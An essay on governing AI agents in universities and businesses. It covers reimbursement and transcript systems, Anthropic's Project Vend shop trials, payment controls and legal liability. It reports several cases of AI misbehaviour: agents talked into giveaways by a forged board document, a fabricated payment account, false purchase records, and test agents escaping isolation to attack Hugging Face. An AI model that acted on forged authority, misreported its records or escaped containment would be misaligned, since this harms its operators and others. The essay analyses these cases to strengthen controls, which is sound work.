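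Camplese and Callahan are closer than the staff-or-software question suggests. Both expect agents to have identities and limited access. They differ mainly over which office keeps an agent's records, which affects whether anyone has to review those records after the agent starts work.

### An agent that reviews reimbursement exceptions

One of Camplese's examples is an agent that processes reimbursement exceptions. Suppose a lecturer claims $240 for a hotel room when the university's limit is $180, and explains that a cancelled flight left her with no cheaper choice. The expense system flags the claim, and someone in the finance office normally decides whether to accept the explanation. An agent could read the receipt and the explanation, compare them with the policy, and pay the claim, refuse it or ask for more information.

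| Question | If the university governs the agent as staff | If it governs the agent as software |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it? | The finance manager who would approve a new post | The intake reviewers, with finance as the department making the request |
| Who supervises it? | A named manager who reviews its decisions | A product owner, who may follow faults and renewals more closely than decisions |
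| What happens when its owner leaves? | Another manager inherits it with the rest of the team | It keeps running until an access review or contract renewal exposes the gap |
| Who answers a wrongly refused claimant? | The agent's supervisor | The finance office, possibly after the help desk and the vendor |

The university needs to approve the agent partly as software and partly as staff. Intake reviewers can judge whether a vendor should receive staff members' receipts, but they have no special insight into whether a cancelled flight justifies an extra $60. A finance manager can judge the expense but may not notice that the contract lets the vendor keep the receipts.

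Personnel rules provide better supervision than software rules, provided that the supervisor does more than handle complaints. Lecturers complain about wrongly refused claims, but hardly anyone complains when the university pays a claim it should have refused, so the supervisor has to sample payments as well as refusals. Personnel rules should also work better when an agent's owner leaves, but only if the registry is connected to personnel records.

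Neither approach by itself gets the lecturer her $60. Camplese asks whether the developer, the product owner who defined the agent's job or the chief information officer whose organisation deployed it is responsible for an agent's error. Each might explain part of the error, but the lecturer needs someone who can reopen the claim and pay it. That should probably be the finance manager who would have been responsible if a clerk had refused it. The university can argue with the vendor about the cost afterwards.

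Universities already use software for tasks similar to those an agent might do. In February, SLAC, a national laboratory that Stanford operates, announced a trial of an AI auditing tool. According to *SAP Concur Verify Pilot Implementation* (2026), the tool checks receipts as the first step in approving every domestic expense report. Claimants may see a message that their report "has been selected for Expense Report Auditing". The message does not mention AI, and "selected" may suggest that something looked wrong, although the tool checks every domestic report. Claimants need to do nothing unless the Travel Office asks for more information, so they have an office to deal with.

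Washington State University's *New Expense Protect tool uses machine learning to detect duplicate records* describes a simpler system, launched in July 2025. It compares each claim's amount, currency, date, item and payee with six months of other reports and asks the claimant to correct likely duplicates. In testing, it found six duplicates that the university had already paid among 8,691 reports, and 12 more in progress. Workday's *WSU’s modernization* credits the tool with stopping more than $20,000 in duplicates in six months and saving 160 staff hours a year, about three a week. Because the tool seemed reliable, the university also raised the amount above which staff audit a claim by hand. The tool matches patterns and is not an agent, but this change shows how a university can hand over authority without changing a permission. Workday bases its claim of "100% accuracy" on two duplicates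 the tool flagged within hours of starting, which doesn't show how many it missed.

Oracle already has a product closer to Camplese's example. Its *Expenses Agent* handles exceptions in the background and escalates "only true anomalies" for audit review, so it helps decide which of its own decisions a person will see. A finance office that used it would need to check a sample of the decisions it did not escalate.

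### What campuses tell staff

Several universities have issued guidance on agents, mostly for employees who want to use one for their own work. Stanford warns that an agent can create or change records in personnel, finance and research systems, and could, for example, misread a spreadsheet and then update records from it. It advises staff to try an agent in a test environment, start with small batches and require confirmation before the agent sends messages or deletes or buys anything.

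The University of Kansas, which warned that agents could change grades, tells staff not to let agents control live sessions in clinical, personnel, finance or research systems. It says units that want to automate official functions such as grading or admissions should first obtain a documented review. This caution seems right for grades because, although a registrar can correct a wrong grade in seconds, the student may already have lost a scholarship or a place on the next course.

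Under the University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance*, updated on 31 August 2026, an agent's actions count as those of "the person or system account that authorized it". The university requires a person to review high-impact actions, including changes to data, financial actions and messages to outsiders, before they happen. If nobody can supervise an agent effectively, the university says staff should reconsider whether to use it.

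Vermont's rule clearly makes a professor responsible when the professor's agent deletes a shared folder. It works less well for a reimbursement agent that runs overnight for the whole finance office. Such an agent would probably use a system account, so the office would still have to name someone who is responsible for it and can explain to a lecturer why a claim was refused.

The University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence: Agentic AI Risks and User Responsibilities* requires the university's security team to review a vendor's system again whenever the product changes, particularly when the vendor introduces a new version of the model, and whenever the university's use changes significantly. This fixes the main weakness of reviewing a system only at intake, but it could be expensive because vendors may replace the model behind a product several times a year.

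### Vendors and student records

A university's use of an agent on student records must comply with the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a US law that generally requires a student's consent before a university discloses identifiable information from education records. One exception covers "school officials" with a legitimate educational interest, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) allows an outside contractor to count as a school official.

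U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* sets four conditions:

- the contractor performs a service for which the university would otherwise use employees;
- the university directly controls how the contractor uses and maintains the records;
- the contractor uses the information only for the purpose for which it received it, and follows the limits on passing it on;
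- the contractor meets the criteria for school officials in the university's annual notice of FERPA rights.

The school official here is the vendor, which can sign a contract, and not its software, so the first condition does not support Camplese even though it compares the contractor's work with an employee's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* describes the exception as a way of designating a vendor as "an agent of a school", using "agent" in the older sense of someone who acts for another. If the university builds an agent and runs it entirely on its own computers, there may be no outside vendor to designate.

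Direct control is the condition most likely to cause trouble. AACRAO's *Ask the FERPA Professors*, an advice column from the US registrars' association, warns that many vendors ask universities to accept standard online terms instead of negotiating a contract. The columnist had not seen the practice become more common, but considered it a significant compliance risk for student data. If a vendor can change its terms without the university's agreement, the university will find it hard to argue that it controls what happens to the records.

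FERPA also leaves much of the accountability question open. A vendor could meet all four conditions and its agent could still file a transcript under the wrong student. The lecturer's hotel claim is not an education record, although a student's claim for conference travel might be.

The University of St. Thomas in Minnesota tags its data and keeps it in separate domains by subject. Jena Zangs, its chief data and AI officer, explains in the university's *In the News* that agents therefore "don't have to have access to the entire database". The highest tier in the university's *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* includes systems that coordinate work across several domains or university systems with little or no human intervention. These systems need executive review.

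This applies least privilege with a boundary that an office can recognise fairly easily. It also limits what an agent can judge. Suppose a lecturer with a back injury has permission to book a more expensive seat, and only the personnel office holds the record. A reimbursement agent confined to finance data would see an unexplained overspend. It should pass the claim to a person who is allowed to check the record, which seems safer than giving the agent access to medical information to handle a few claims.

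### Transcripts at UC San Diego

The University of California, San Diego, already has a system that does registry work, handling about 60,000 transcripts a year. UC San Diego's *Transcript Matching* describes how the system reads incoming transcripts, extracts names and other identifiers, compares them with student records and scores its confidence in each match. Staff review the uncertain matches. The university reports five errors in a sample of more than 3,700, an accuracy of 99.86%.

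That is a good result, but at the same rate 60,000 transcripts would produce about 80 errors a year. It isn't clear how many of the five errors were matches the system had scored as certain. Those errors matter most because staff review only the uncertain matches. A student whose transcript goes into someone else's file may discover the problem only when an expected credit fails to appear.

The university calls the system a workflow and does not specify whether it uses a language model, so it may not be an AI agent. It could still be an institutional actor, like the payroll program, if it files high-confidence matches without anyone approving them. The definition seems more useful for identifying systems that need an owner than for identifying what is distinctive about agents.

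UC San Diego combines parts of both positions. It treats the matcher as a software service, but assigns it a central technical team and an owner in student services, and its measures include the error rate and the number of cases sent to staff. The university's *TritonAI Strategy* requires teams to name an owner and a route for escalating problems "before people depend on it". This gives Camplese most of the supervision he wants without a position number. The university also reports that an AI contract reviewer cut one review process from 120 minutes to 11. A qualified person still reviews its findings and proposed changes, so it is a drafting aid whose value depends on what that person can check in 11 minutes.

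Molloy University in New York uses software that its vendor calls an AI agent. CollegeVine's *How Molloy University scaled transcript processing* (2026) reports that applications rose 68% in four years with no increase in admissions staff. From summer 2025 the agent recalculated applicants' grade averages, and it initially processed 55% of transcripts automatically. The 55% figure comes from marketing material and measures volume. The error rate matters more to applicants, who may never see the recalculated average sent to the admissions office.

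### A map of automated systems

Callahan's approach relies on new systems passing through intake, but Tom Smith doubts that they do. Smith, an international relations scholar at the University of Portsmouth and academic director of the Royal Air Force College, writes mainly about British universities. In *AI has moved into universities' engine room*, Smith (2026) argues that most of these universities have no reliable list of where they use AI or automated decisions. The IT department manages some systems and the registry others, while procurement teams sign contracts for features that nobody has examined. Vendors then add more features in routine upgrades, which "glide past existing oversight mechanisms".

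Smith wants a live inventory of each significant system, the decisions it shapes, the data it uses and the groups responsible for it. He offers no survey to support his claim about most universities, though Camplese's account of what he reports to the UT System is consistent with it. UC San Diego's public pages name owners and human checks for individual systems, which suggests that some universities can do better.

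One reader objected that timetabling, which Smith includes, uses ordinary algorithms, not AI. That is a fair criticism of Smith's label, but it doesn't weaken the case for a list. The transcript matcher should be listed whether or not it contains a language model, because a wrong match affects a student either way. Organising the list by what systems can change would avoid the argument over what counts as AI.

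Smith (2026), in *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don’t Need AI Lock-In*, extends the argument to purchasing. A university chooses a platform, staff build their work around it and connect other systems to it, and agents eventually act across those systems. Nobody decided at the start that the university would depend on the platform this much, but leaving it now means rebuilding that work. The vendor's settings can also become the rules in practice. For example, a regulation may let each academic decide on AI use in assessments, while the settings in the teaching software determine what students can do.

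Smith thinks authority can shift to software even when a person formally keeps the decision. He imagines software that recommends which students need help to avoid dropping out. If staff accept nearly every recommendation, the university can truthfully say that a human decides, but the software largely determines who gets attention. As with hospitals' drafts, though, frequent acceptance may only mean that the recommendations are good. Washington State's higher audit threshold is a more concrete example of this shift, though the university made an identifiable decision in that case.

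He proposes that the university control the rules on identity, data access and permitted use in its own layer, with interchangeable models underneath. He points to the University of New South Wales, which is developing an environment with several models alongside a ChatGPT deployment for more than 80,000 students and staff. UC San Diego similarly wants to change models without rebuilding each service. This approach should reduce dependence on one vendor, but a replacement model might produce a different decision on the same reimbursement claim, so Minnesota's repeat review would still be necessary.

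### Senates, registrars and boards

The choice between staff and software also affects who has the right to approve an agent. In most US universities, a governing board has final legal authority and leaves daily administration to the president. The faculty, often through an elected senate, decide or advise on academic standards such as degree requirements. The registrar keeps the official record and applies those standards.

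Transfer credit crosses these lines because someone has to judge whether a course from another college is equivalent to a local one, which is partly an academic question. The University of Utah's *Transfer Process Improvement* (2025) assigns the evaluation of lower-division courses to the registrar's office. If a department has to review a course and is late, the student receives general elective credit by default. The University of Colorado Boulder centralised its evaluations under a new team in the registrar's office from July 2026. Its *Transfer Credit and Degree Audit Centralization* (2026) traces the change to a directive from two provosts, the university's senior academic officers. If either registrar later gave this work to an agent, administrators might see a new clerical tool, while faculty might see software making an academic judgement.

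A technology executive committee has final authority over AI at UT Austin. An advisory group that includes academic leaders, lawyers and students can recommend policies, and individual colleges decide on their own projects. UT Austin's *Latest Stories* also describes a 15-member advisory committee of faculty, students and officials. The finance office that wrote the expense policy would presumably also need a say in how a reimbursement agent is governed.

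Georgia Tech's executive vice president for administration and finance owns the university's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Administrative and Employment Contexts Policy* (2026). The policy lists the offices that reviewed it, including the provost's, internal audit and procurement, but no faculty senate. That is defensible for hotel claims, but the same route would be harder to defend for approving an agent that evaluates courses or changes grades.

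Smith wants governing boards to insist on knowing who owns any system that materially affects students' progress, degree results or welfare, who can change its settings, and what students and staff can do if it appears to be wrong. A board could do this without reviewing every agent itself. The registrar or finance manager who answers the board would need the authority to change the system's settings or overturn its decisions.

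## Money: Anthropic's shop-running agent and the control of payments

A university's reimbursement agent would pay claims under a policy that people had written. In 2025 Anthropic gave an agent built on its Claude model more commercial freedom than that. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claudius's instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

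### A month of trading at a loss

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, covers about a month in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent chose the stock, decided when to reorder, set the checkout prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It was an institutional actor in those respects, because nobody approved each price or message. It had less power to buy than it appeared to, because its email tool could not reach real wholesalers. Staff of Andon Labs, the start-up that ran the experiment with Anthropic, acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

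The shop lost money. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost. The steepest fall in its net worth came from buying cubes and selling them at a loss. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. After an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

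A finance department would worry more that Claudius, for a time, told customers to pay into a made-up account on Venmo, a payment app. The model had generated the account name, and nothing checked it against the shop's real account. Anthropic later gave Claudius a tool that creates payment links, mainly so that it could collect money before placing an order. Such a tool should also prevent this error, because the account details come from the payment software, not the model.

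### Procedures and a supervising agent

Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had software for tracking customers and orders. It still couldn't make payments itself, so a person checked every purchase. The business opened shops in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

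Anthropic considers mandatory procedures one of the most effective changes. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. It is hard to judge how much of the improvement came from the procedures, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and its employees had also begun to tire of haggling.

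Claudius also got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, so customers kept getting money back in other ways. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite Cash. Cash's job was to catch others' mistakes with money, but it made a trivial one of its own in a message that gave a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

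Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, as Anthropic acknowledges, shared many of its blind spots. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, under which the two sides would settle any difference from the market price, and neither agent saw a problem. Another employee, who had no formal part in approving the contract, stopped it by telling them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. A third agent, which designed and ordered branded clothing, did better than Cash, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its work was clearly separate from Claudius's. Dividing the work seems to have helped more than adding a second opinion from the same model.

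### Forged board papers in a newsroom

In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal let Claudius run a vending kiosk in its newsroom for three weeks. Wilkins's *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* reports that a person approved each order at first, and that Claudius could later spend up to $80 an order by itself from a starting balance of $1,000. Nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One persuaded the agent to hold a free-for-all, and another cited an invented company rule to make it stop charging. Claudius went more than $1,000 into the red. Its purchases included a live fish and a PlayStation 5, which costs several times the $80 limit. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a person approved the console or the limit failed.

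Anthropic then supplied a newer model and a second agent, Cash, as manager, and for a while the prices held. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, then forged minutes in which a board suspended Cash's authority to approve anything and halted all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash. According to the Journal's account, republished by To Vima, Cash discussed the decision with Claudius and accepted it, and everything was free again. Their discussion added no new evidence because both agents were judging the same forgery. A human manager could have phoned one of the supposed directors.

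An Andon Labs agent called Vendo did better in 2026, when Fortune's staff tested it with a fake letter on hotel letterhead. It refused to act on the letter, though possibly because the goods the staff had asked for included firearms and marijuana. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the same agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, told the magazine that he doubted humans could run the vending business much better. He has an obvious interest in that view, but he also conceded that agents do worse in messier businesses and when they handle many requests at once.

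### A shop with its own payment card

Andon Labs opened such a business in April 2026: Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by an agent called Luna. Luna received $100,000 and a debit card, and it handles the shop's banking, purchasing and bookkeeping. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post under Luna's name, describes how the agent "researched and approved orders" for tinned seafood and greeting cards. The same agent therefore chose the goods, approved the orders, paid for them and recorded the purchases.

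Reports conflict on how much money the shop lost. In August, Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported that Luna was "down $62,000", which would leave $38,000. A month later, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that a little over $60,000 remained. One report may have confused the loss with the balance. Both reported that the shop was losing money. Sales had brought in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for the model alone. Five months' rent at $7,500 is $37,500, so the size of the loss depends heavily on whether Luna's budget covers the lease.

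Luna also made a mistake similar to Claudius's Venmo mistake. When an employee who had forgotten her bank card asked for a small advance on her wages, Luna offered to send the money from a Venmo account it did not have.

Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so they can turn to the company if Luna gets their wages wrong. Software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts people who can step in, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). This monitoring may catch Luna breaking a rule, but it would be less likely to catch a poor decision that the rules allow, such as charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

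| Version | Who controlled spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office, first phase | Andon Labs, posing as the wholesaler | A loss over about a month |
| Anthropic's offices, second phase | A person who checked each purchase | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Wall Street Journal newsroom | A person, then Claudius alone up to $80 an order | More than $1,000 in the red |
| Andon Market | Luna, with a debit card and $100,000 | Not yet profitable after five months |

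### From a snack shop to a finance department

These experiments can't show how often an agent would make a bad payment in a company. The sums were small, the customers were often trying to trick the agent for fun, and nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager. Anthropic's Logan Graham told the Journal that the model in the newsroom had fewer safeguards than the version Anthropic's customers use. Sonnet 3.7 is now several generations old, although Luna, running on the much newer Claude Fable 5, was still overlooking late arrivals in July 2026.

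The results may apply to companies even though the shop's customers were 70 journalists playfully trying to get things like a free PlayStation. Companies receive forged invoices and emails from people posing as executives, and those people want money more than the journalists did. Long's forgery worked even though the Journal described it as obviously AI-generated. Finance departments do have better defences than the shop had, including approved supplier lists and banks that can query a transfer. The shop's most useful evidence is probably about supervision, because Cash had a manager's title and powers but was not an independent check.

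### One invoice and four people

Separation of duties is meant to provide that independence. Suppose a company needs 40 chairs at $150 each. An office manager requests them, and a budget holder approves the $6,000. When the invoice arrives, a payments clerk compares it with the order and the delivery note, then sends the money to the account on file. At the end of the month, an accountant reconciles the payment by comparing the company's books with outside records, such as the bank statement and the supplier's statement of what it is owed.

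Suppose someone posing as the supplier emails new bank details before the clerk pays. The clerk should phone the supplier on a number the company already had. If she doesn't, the accountant may notice that the supplier's statement still shows $6,000 outstanding. Either check can fail, and four people can conspire, but a fraudster has to get past people looking at different records.

If one agent does all four jobs, it may accept the email, change the account on file, match the invoice to its own order and send the money. The company's books then show $6,000 paid to the supplier and its bank statement shows $6,000 leaving, so the reconciliation succeeds. The company finds out about the fraud when the real supplier asks to be paid.

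| Step | What a separate person checks | One agent does every step | Four copies of one model, each with its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Whether the office needs 40 chairs | Nobody else confirms the need | The requesting copy cannot approve or pay |
| Approve | Whether the price and supplier are reasonable | The agent approves its own choice | A second review, prone to the same errors |
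| Pay | Whether the invoice, delivery and bank account match | The agent can pay an account it has just added | The paying copy cannot edit the supplier file, but may trust a forged change to it |
| Reconcile | Whether outside records agree with the books | The agent compares the payment with its own entries | A fresh comparison, useful if this copy obtains the supplier's statement itself |

Using four copies still preserves some protection if each has its own account and only the permissions for its step. A hidden instruction in an email to the requesting copy can't make that copy release money. But the company loses independent judgement. If two unrelated reviewers each miss one forged invoice in ten, they will both miss about 10 in every 1,000. Two copies of a model with the same error rate will let 100 through if they always miss the same ones. In both cases, an audit log would show two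 approvals for each forged invoice that got through. Real copies would probably fall between these two cases, since they may see different documents and have different instructions.

Anthropic also warned in 2025 that agents built on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons across an economy. A company could use models from different providers, but they may all accept the same convincing forgery. It is more useful to give the second checker evidence that the first did not select, such as the supplier's statement, and to have a person approve any change of bank details.

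### Why a limit per payment is not enough

The newsroom's limit was $80 per order, but Claudius had only $1,000 to spend. Twelve orders at the limit and a thirteenth for $40 would have emptied the balance without breaking the rule.

The same problem is bigger when the account holds more money. Suppose a company lets an agent make payments of up to $500 from an account holding $100,000, with no daily limit on the total. The agent can empty the account in 200 permitted payments. At one payment a minute, an error that starts at 6 p.m. could empty the account by 9:20 p.m. A clerk could make the same payments, but would probably question them well before the 200th.

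A daily limit of $2,000 would stop the agent after four payments. The loss should then be around $2,000 if a finance officer checks the account every morning, but it could reach $60,000 if the first check is the reconciliation after 30 days. The limit also has to apply to the bank account rather than to each agent, because five agents with separate limits could spend $10,000 a day between them.

Even with a daily limit, the agent could make a large payment without approval. The $6,000 invoice for chairs is too large for it to pay at once, so the invoice should go to a person, but the agent could split it into 12 payments of $500 and finish in three days. It could do this without any dishonest purpose. An agent told to clear overdue invoices may simply find that smaller payments go through when a large one is refused. The payment system should therefore add up what the company pays each supplier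 and send the total for approval once it passes a threshold. These rules should be in software that the agent cannot change, because in the newsroom Cash lost its authority to approve requests once the agents accepted a forged document.

### Agents and financial control in 2026

Professional bodies now treat AI as part of financial control. In February 2026, COSO, a US committee whose framework companies use to design and test their controls, published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*. The document applies that framework to AI and includes tools for mapping controls and assessing risks, according to Lamb's *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* (2026). It classifies AI by capability, according to *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Uniqus that covers separation of duties and fraud risk in AI-run processes. Sorting finance software this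 way is sensible because a product that reads invoices needs different controls from one that pays them, even if the same vendor sells both.

To apply the guidance to individual uses, Deloitte recommends on its accounting site, IAS Plus, that a company list where it uses generative AI and which business process and controls each use affects. The company should then decide how much human review, approval and separation of duties each use needs, based on its risk and how much a decision depends on the AI's output. An agent that suggests an accounting code for the chairs could therefore need only a sample check, while one that changes a supplier's bank details should need approval for every change.

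It is less certain how many companies have reached this stage. Deloitte reports that 25% of organisations have a fully implemented AI governance programme and 21% have a mature governance model for autonomous agents. Deloitte sells help with such programmes, and "mature" is a loose term. The figures cover agents of every kind, so they don't measure how many companies or banks let an agent release a payment.

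Purchasing agents are easier to find in public, and some vendors leave payment out of them. In September 2026 Anthropic released a blueprint for retailers that includes one agent to help customers fill a basket and another to manage stock, prices and marketing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet* reports that the blueprint has no checkout or payment function, which Anthropic leaves to retailers and partners such as Visa. Shopify and Priceline already run shopping agents on the technology. Anthropic had let agents do more in an internal trial, *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees and the company honoured the deals. Each employee had a $100 budget, which limited their total spending, unlike the newsroom's $80 rule.

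US federal agencies follow an older set of rules, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, issued by GAO, the government's audit office. The 2025 edition puts more emphasis than earlier ones on controls that prevent improper payments. Prevention matters more when an agent can make 200 payments in an evening, because a monthly reconciliation finds improper payments only after the agent has made them.

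### What automation does better

Software can also enforce separation of duties more reliably than people do. In a small office, a manager going on holiday may lend a colleague a password so that invoices keep moving. A payment system can block the account that requested a purchase from approving it. AGA (2026), a presentation from an association of government accountants, makes the same case for building such controls into finance systems. Software can also check every invoice, whereas an auditor would check a sample. Washington State University's detector caught duplicates that staff had missed and already paid.

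Most of these gains come from fixed rules, though, and an agent is less consistent than a fixed program. Claudius brought back the discounts it had abolished. Luna wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it and took months to recommend dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. A company could use an agent to read untidy invoices and draft queries to suppliers, while ordinary software matches the amounts and enforces the limits. Work is divided similarly in medical billing, where an agent may post payments but a person still approves the correction of a refused claim.

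Agents leave unusually full records. Anthropic could count how often Cash had given in to requests for leniency because every request and answer was in writing. Few companies could do that for a human manager, who may agree to a refund in conversation. A complete record can still be false. Vendo, for example, kept notes of purchases it had not made. An accountant who reconciles an agent's payments should therefore get the statements directly from the bank and the suppliers, not from the agent.

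## Air Canada's chatbot and who answers in law for an agent

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about the airline's bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the discount six days after the conversation. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

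The dispute went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. Air Canada had argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also have freed the airline from liability for what its human staff told passengers. Rivers took the argument to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Later accounts, such as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), attribute the separate-entity argument to the airline, but it was Rivers's interpretation of a vaguer claim.

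Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The airline pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers answered that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. He regarded the chatbot as part of the website, for which the airline was responsible.

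The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Based on the decision's own figures for fares, charges and taxes, the damages should have been $670.88, because the full-price tickets cost $10 more than Rivers calculated and the reduced ones would have cost $10 less.

### Why the ruling carries little weight

No court has to follow the decision. McKeen (2024) notes in *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* that the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. The airline relied on contract terms that it never supplied, so Rivers did not have to decide whether clear terms would have protected it.

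A careful company might also win a similar case, since the claim depends on negligence. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but the airline gave him no information about how its chatbot worked, and he did not specify what care would have been enough. A company can check a chatbot's prewritten answers against its policy, but a language model might answer the same question correctly 999 times and wrongly once. A court would then have to decide how much testing counts as reasonable care.

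Moffatt's conversation was 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been the older kind. Sookman (2024), a lawyer's commentary on the case, calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. As far as the decision shows, the chatbot only answered questions, so it was not an AI agent. But it spoke in Air Canada's name without anyone approving each answer, which makes it an institutional actor. The same reasoning could apply to a university registry's assistant that gives a student the wrong withdrawal deadline, although a court would first have to find that the university owed the student a duty of care.

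### Later cases and contracts

Dickinson Wright, a US law firm, expects American courts to reach the same result as Rivers, but the later cases it describes concern different questions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that a company selling AI hiring software was the employer's "agent" and could be liable for discrimination. The supposed agent was the company, not its software. Similarly, a vendor can be a "school official" under the student-records law FERPA. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed in 2025. Both rulings let claims continue without deciding who should pay.

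The law is more settled on contracts that software makes. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an "electronic agent" can bind the person using it even if no human reviewed the deal. The Meta employee who said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission might therefore have had to pay for it. Without this rule, anyone who regretted a purchase could blame the software, and sellers could not rely on automated orders. But the rule is hard on users who did not understand what the agent could buy.

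### What agency law would add

The word "agent" has a much older meaning in law. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. If a company authorises a manager to buy 40 chairs, the company owes the supplier the price. It may owe the price even if the manager placed the order after being privately told to stop buying, as long as the company's own words or conduct gave the supplier good reason to think the manager still had authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority. An employer is also usually liable for harm that an employee causes in the course of the job, but not when the employee goes off on an errand of their own, which lawyers call a frolic.

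Software does not fit this definition because it cannot agree to anything. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Dickinson Wright points out that this makes a deployer's position worse, since a company cannot use the "frolic" defence, which applies when an employee acts for their own purposes outside the job.

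Holding a deployer liable for what its software does is different from treating the software as a legal agent, and Rivers did only the first. If a court treated a chatbot as a legal agent, the company could argue that the chatbot had exceeded its authority. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to pay the injured person, but a chatbot has no money, so the change would give companies a new defence without giving injured people anyone new to sue.

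Apparent authority would limit that defence. A passenger can reasonably assume that an airline lets its chatbot explain fares, so Moffatt would probably have won anyway. A journalist who talked Claudius into giving away a PlayStation would find it harder to claim they believed the shop had authorised the gift. Existing rules on misrepresentation impose a similar limit by requiring reasonable reliance.

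Some legal scholars argue that agency law fits AI badly because many parties shape what an agent does. A developer trains the model, a vendor builds a product around it, a deployer gives it access and an employee sets the task. Agency law can deal with several principals, but it works best when it is clear who authorised an act. When the laboratory agent Ash reset its email at a stranger's request, for example, its owner had authorised the access but not the reset.

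Loyalty is a separate problem because a human agent must put the principal's interests first, whereas an AI agent may also reflect the interests of the company that built it. For example, a shopping agent could favour sellers that pay its provider, and the user might never notice. US senator Mark Warner wants agents that act for consumers to operate like fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to put a client first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Warner introduced his bill, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A fiduciary duty would have to fall on the provider, because the software has no interests of its own to set aside.

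Critics also point out that sanctions do not deter software. A purchasing manager who fears dismissal may refuse a dubious order, but the prospect of bankruptcy did not stop Claudius from giving away stock. This is a good argument against holding the software itself liable. It is a much weaker argument against holding the deployer liable, because a company that expects to pay for bad refunds can lower the agent's spending limit or require a person's approval.

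The objections therefore apply mainly to treating software as a legal agent. Involving several parties is still a problem when only people and companies can be liable, because a deployer may have to pay for a fault in a model it could neither see nor change.

### The FTC chairman's hammer

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's account of an investigation by the evaluation group METR. Many people called it a case of rogue AI.

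Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, rejected that description on 25 September. He promised to "resist this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman, according to Reuters' *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He said companies had announced that agents broke loose, and that audit trails later showed the agents carrying out instructions. He also said at the event that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences", according to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026), published by the conservative outlet Townhall.

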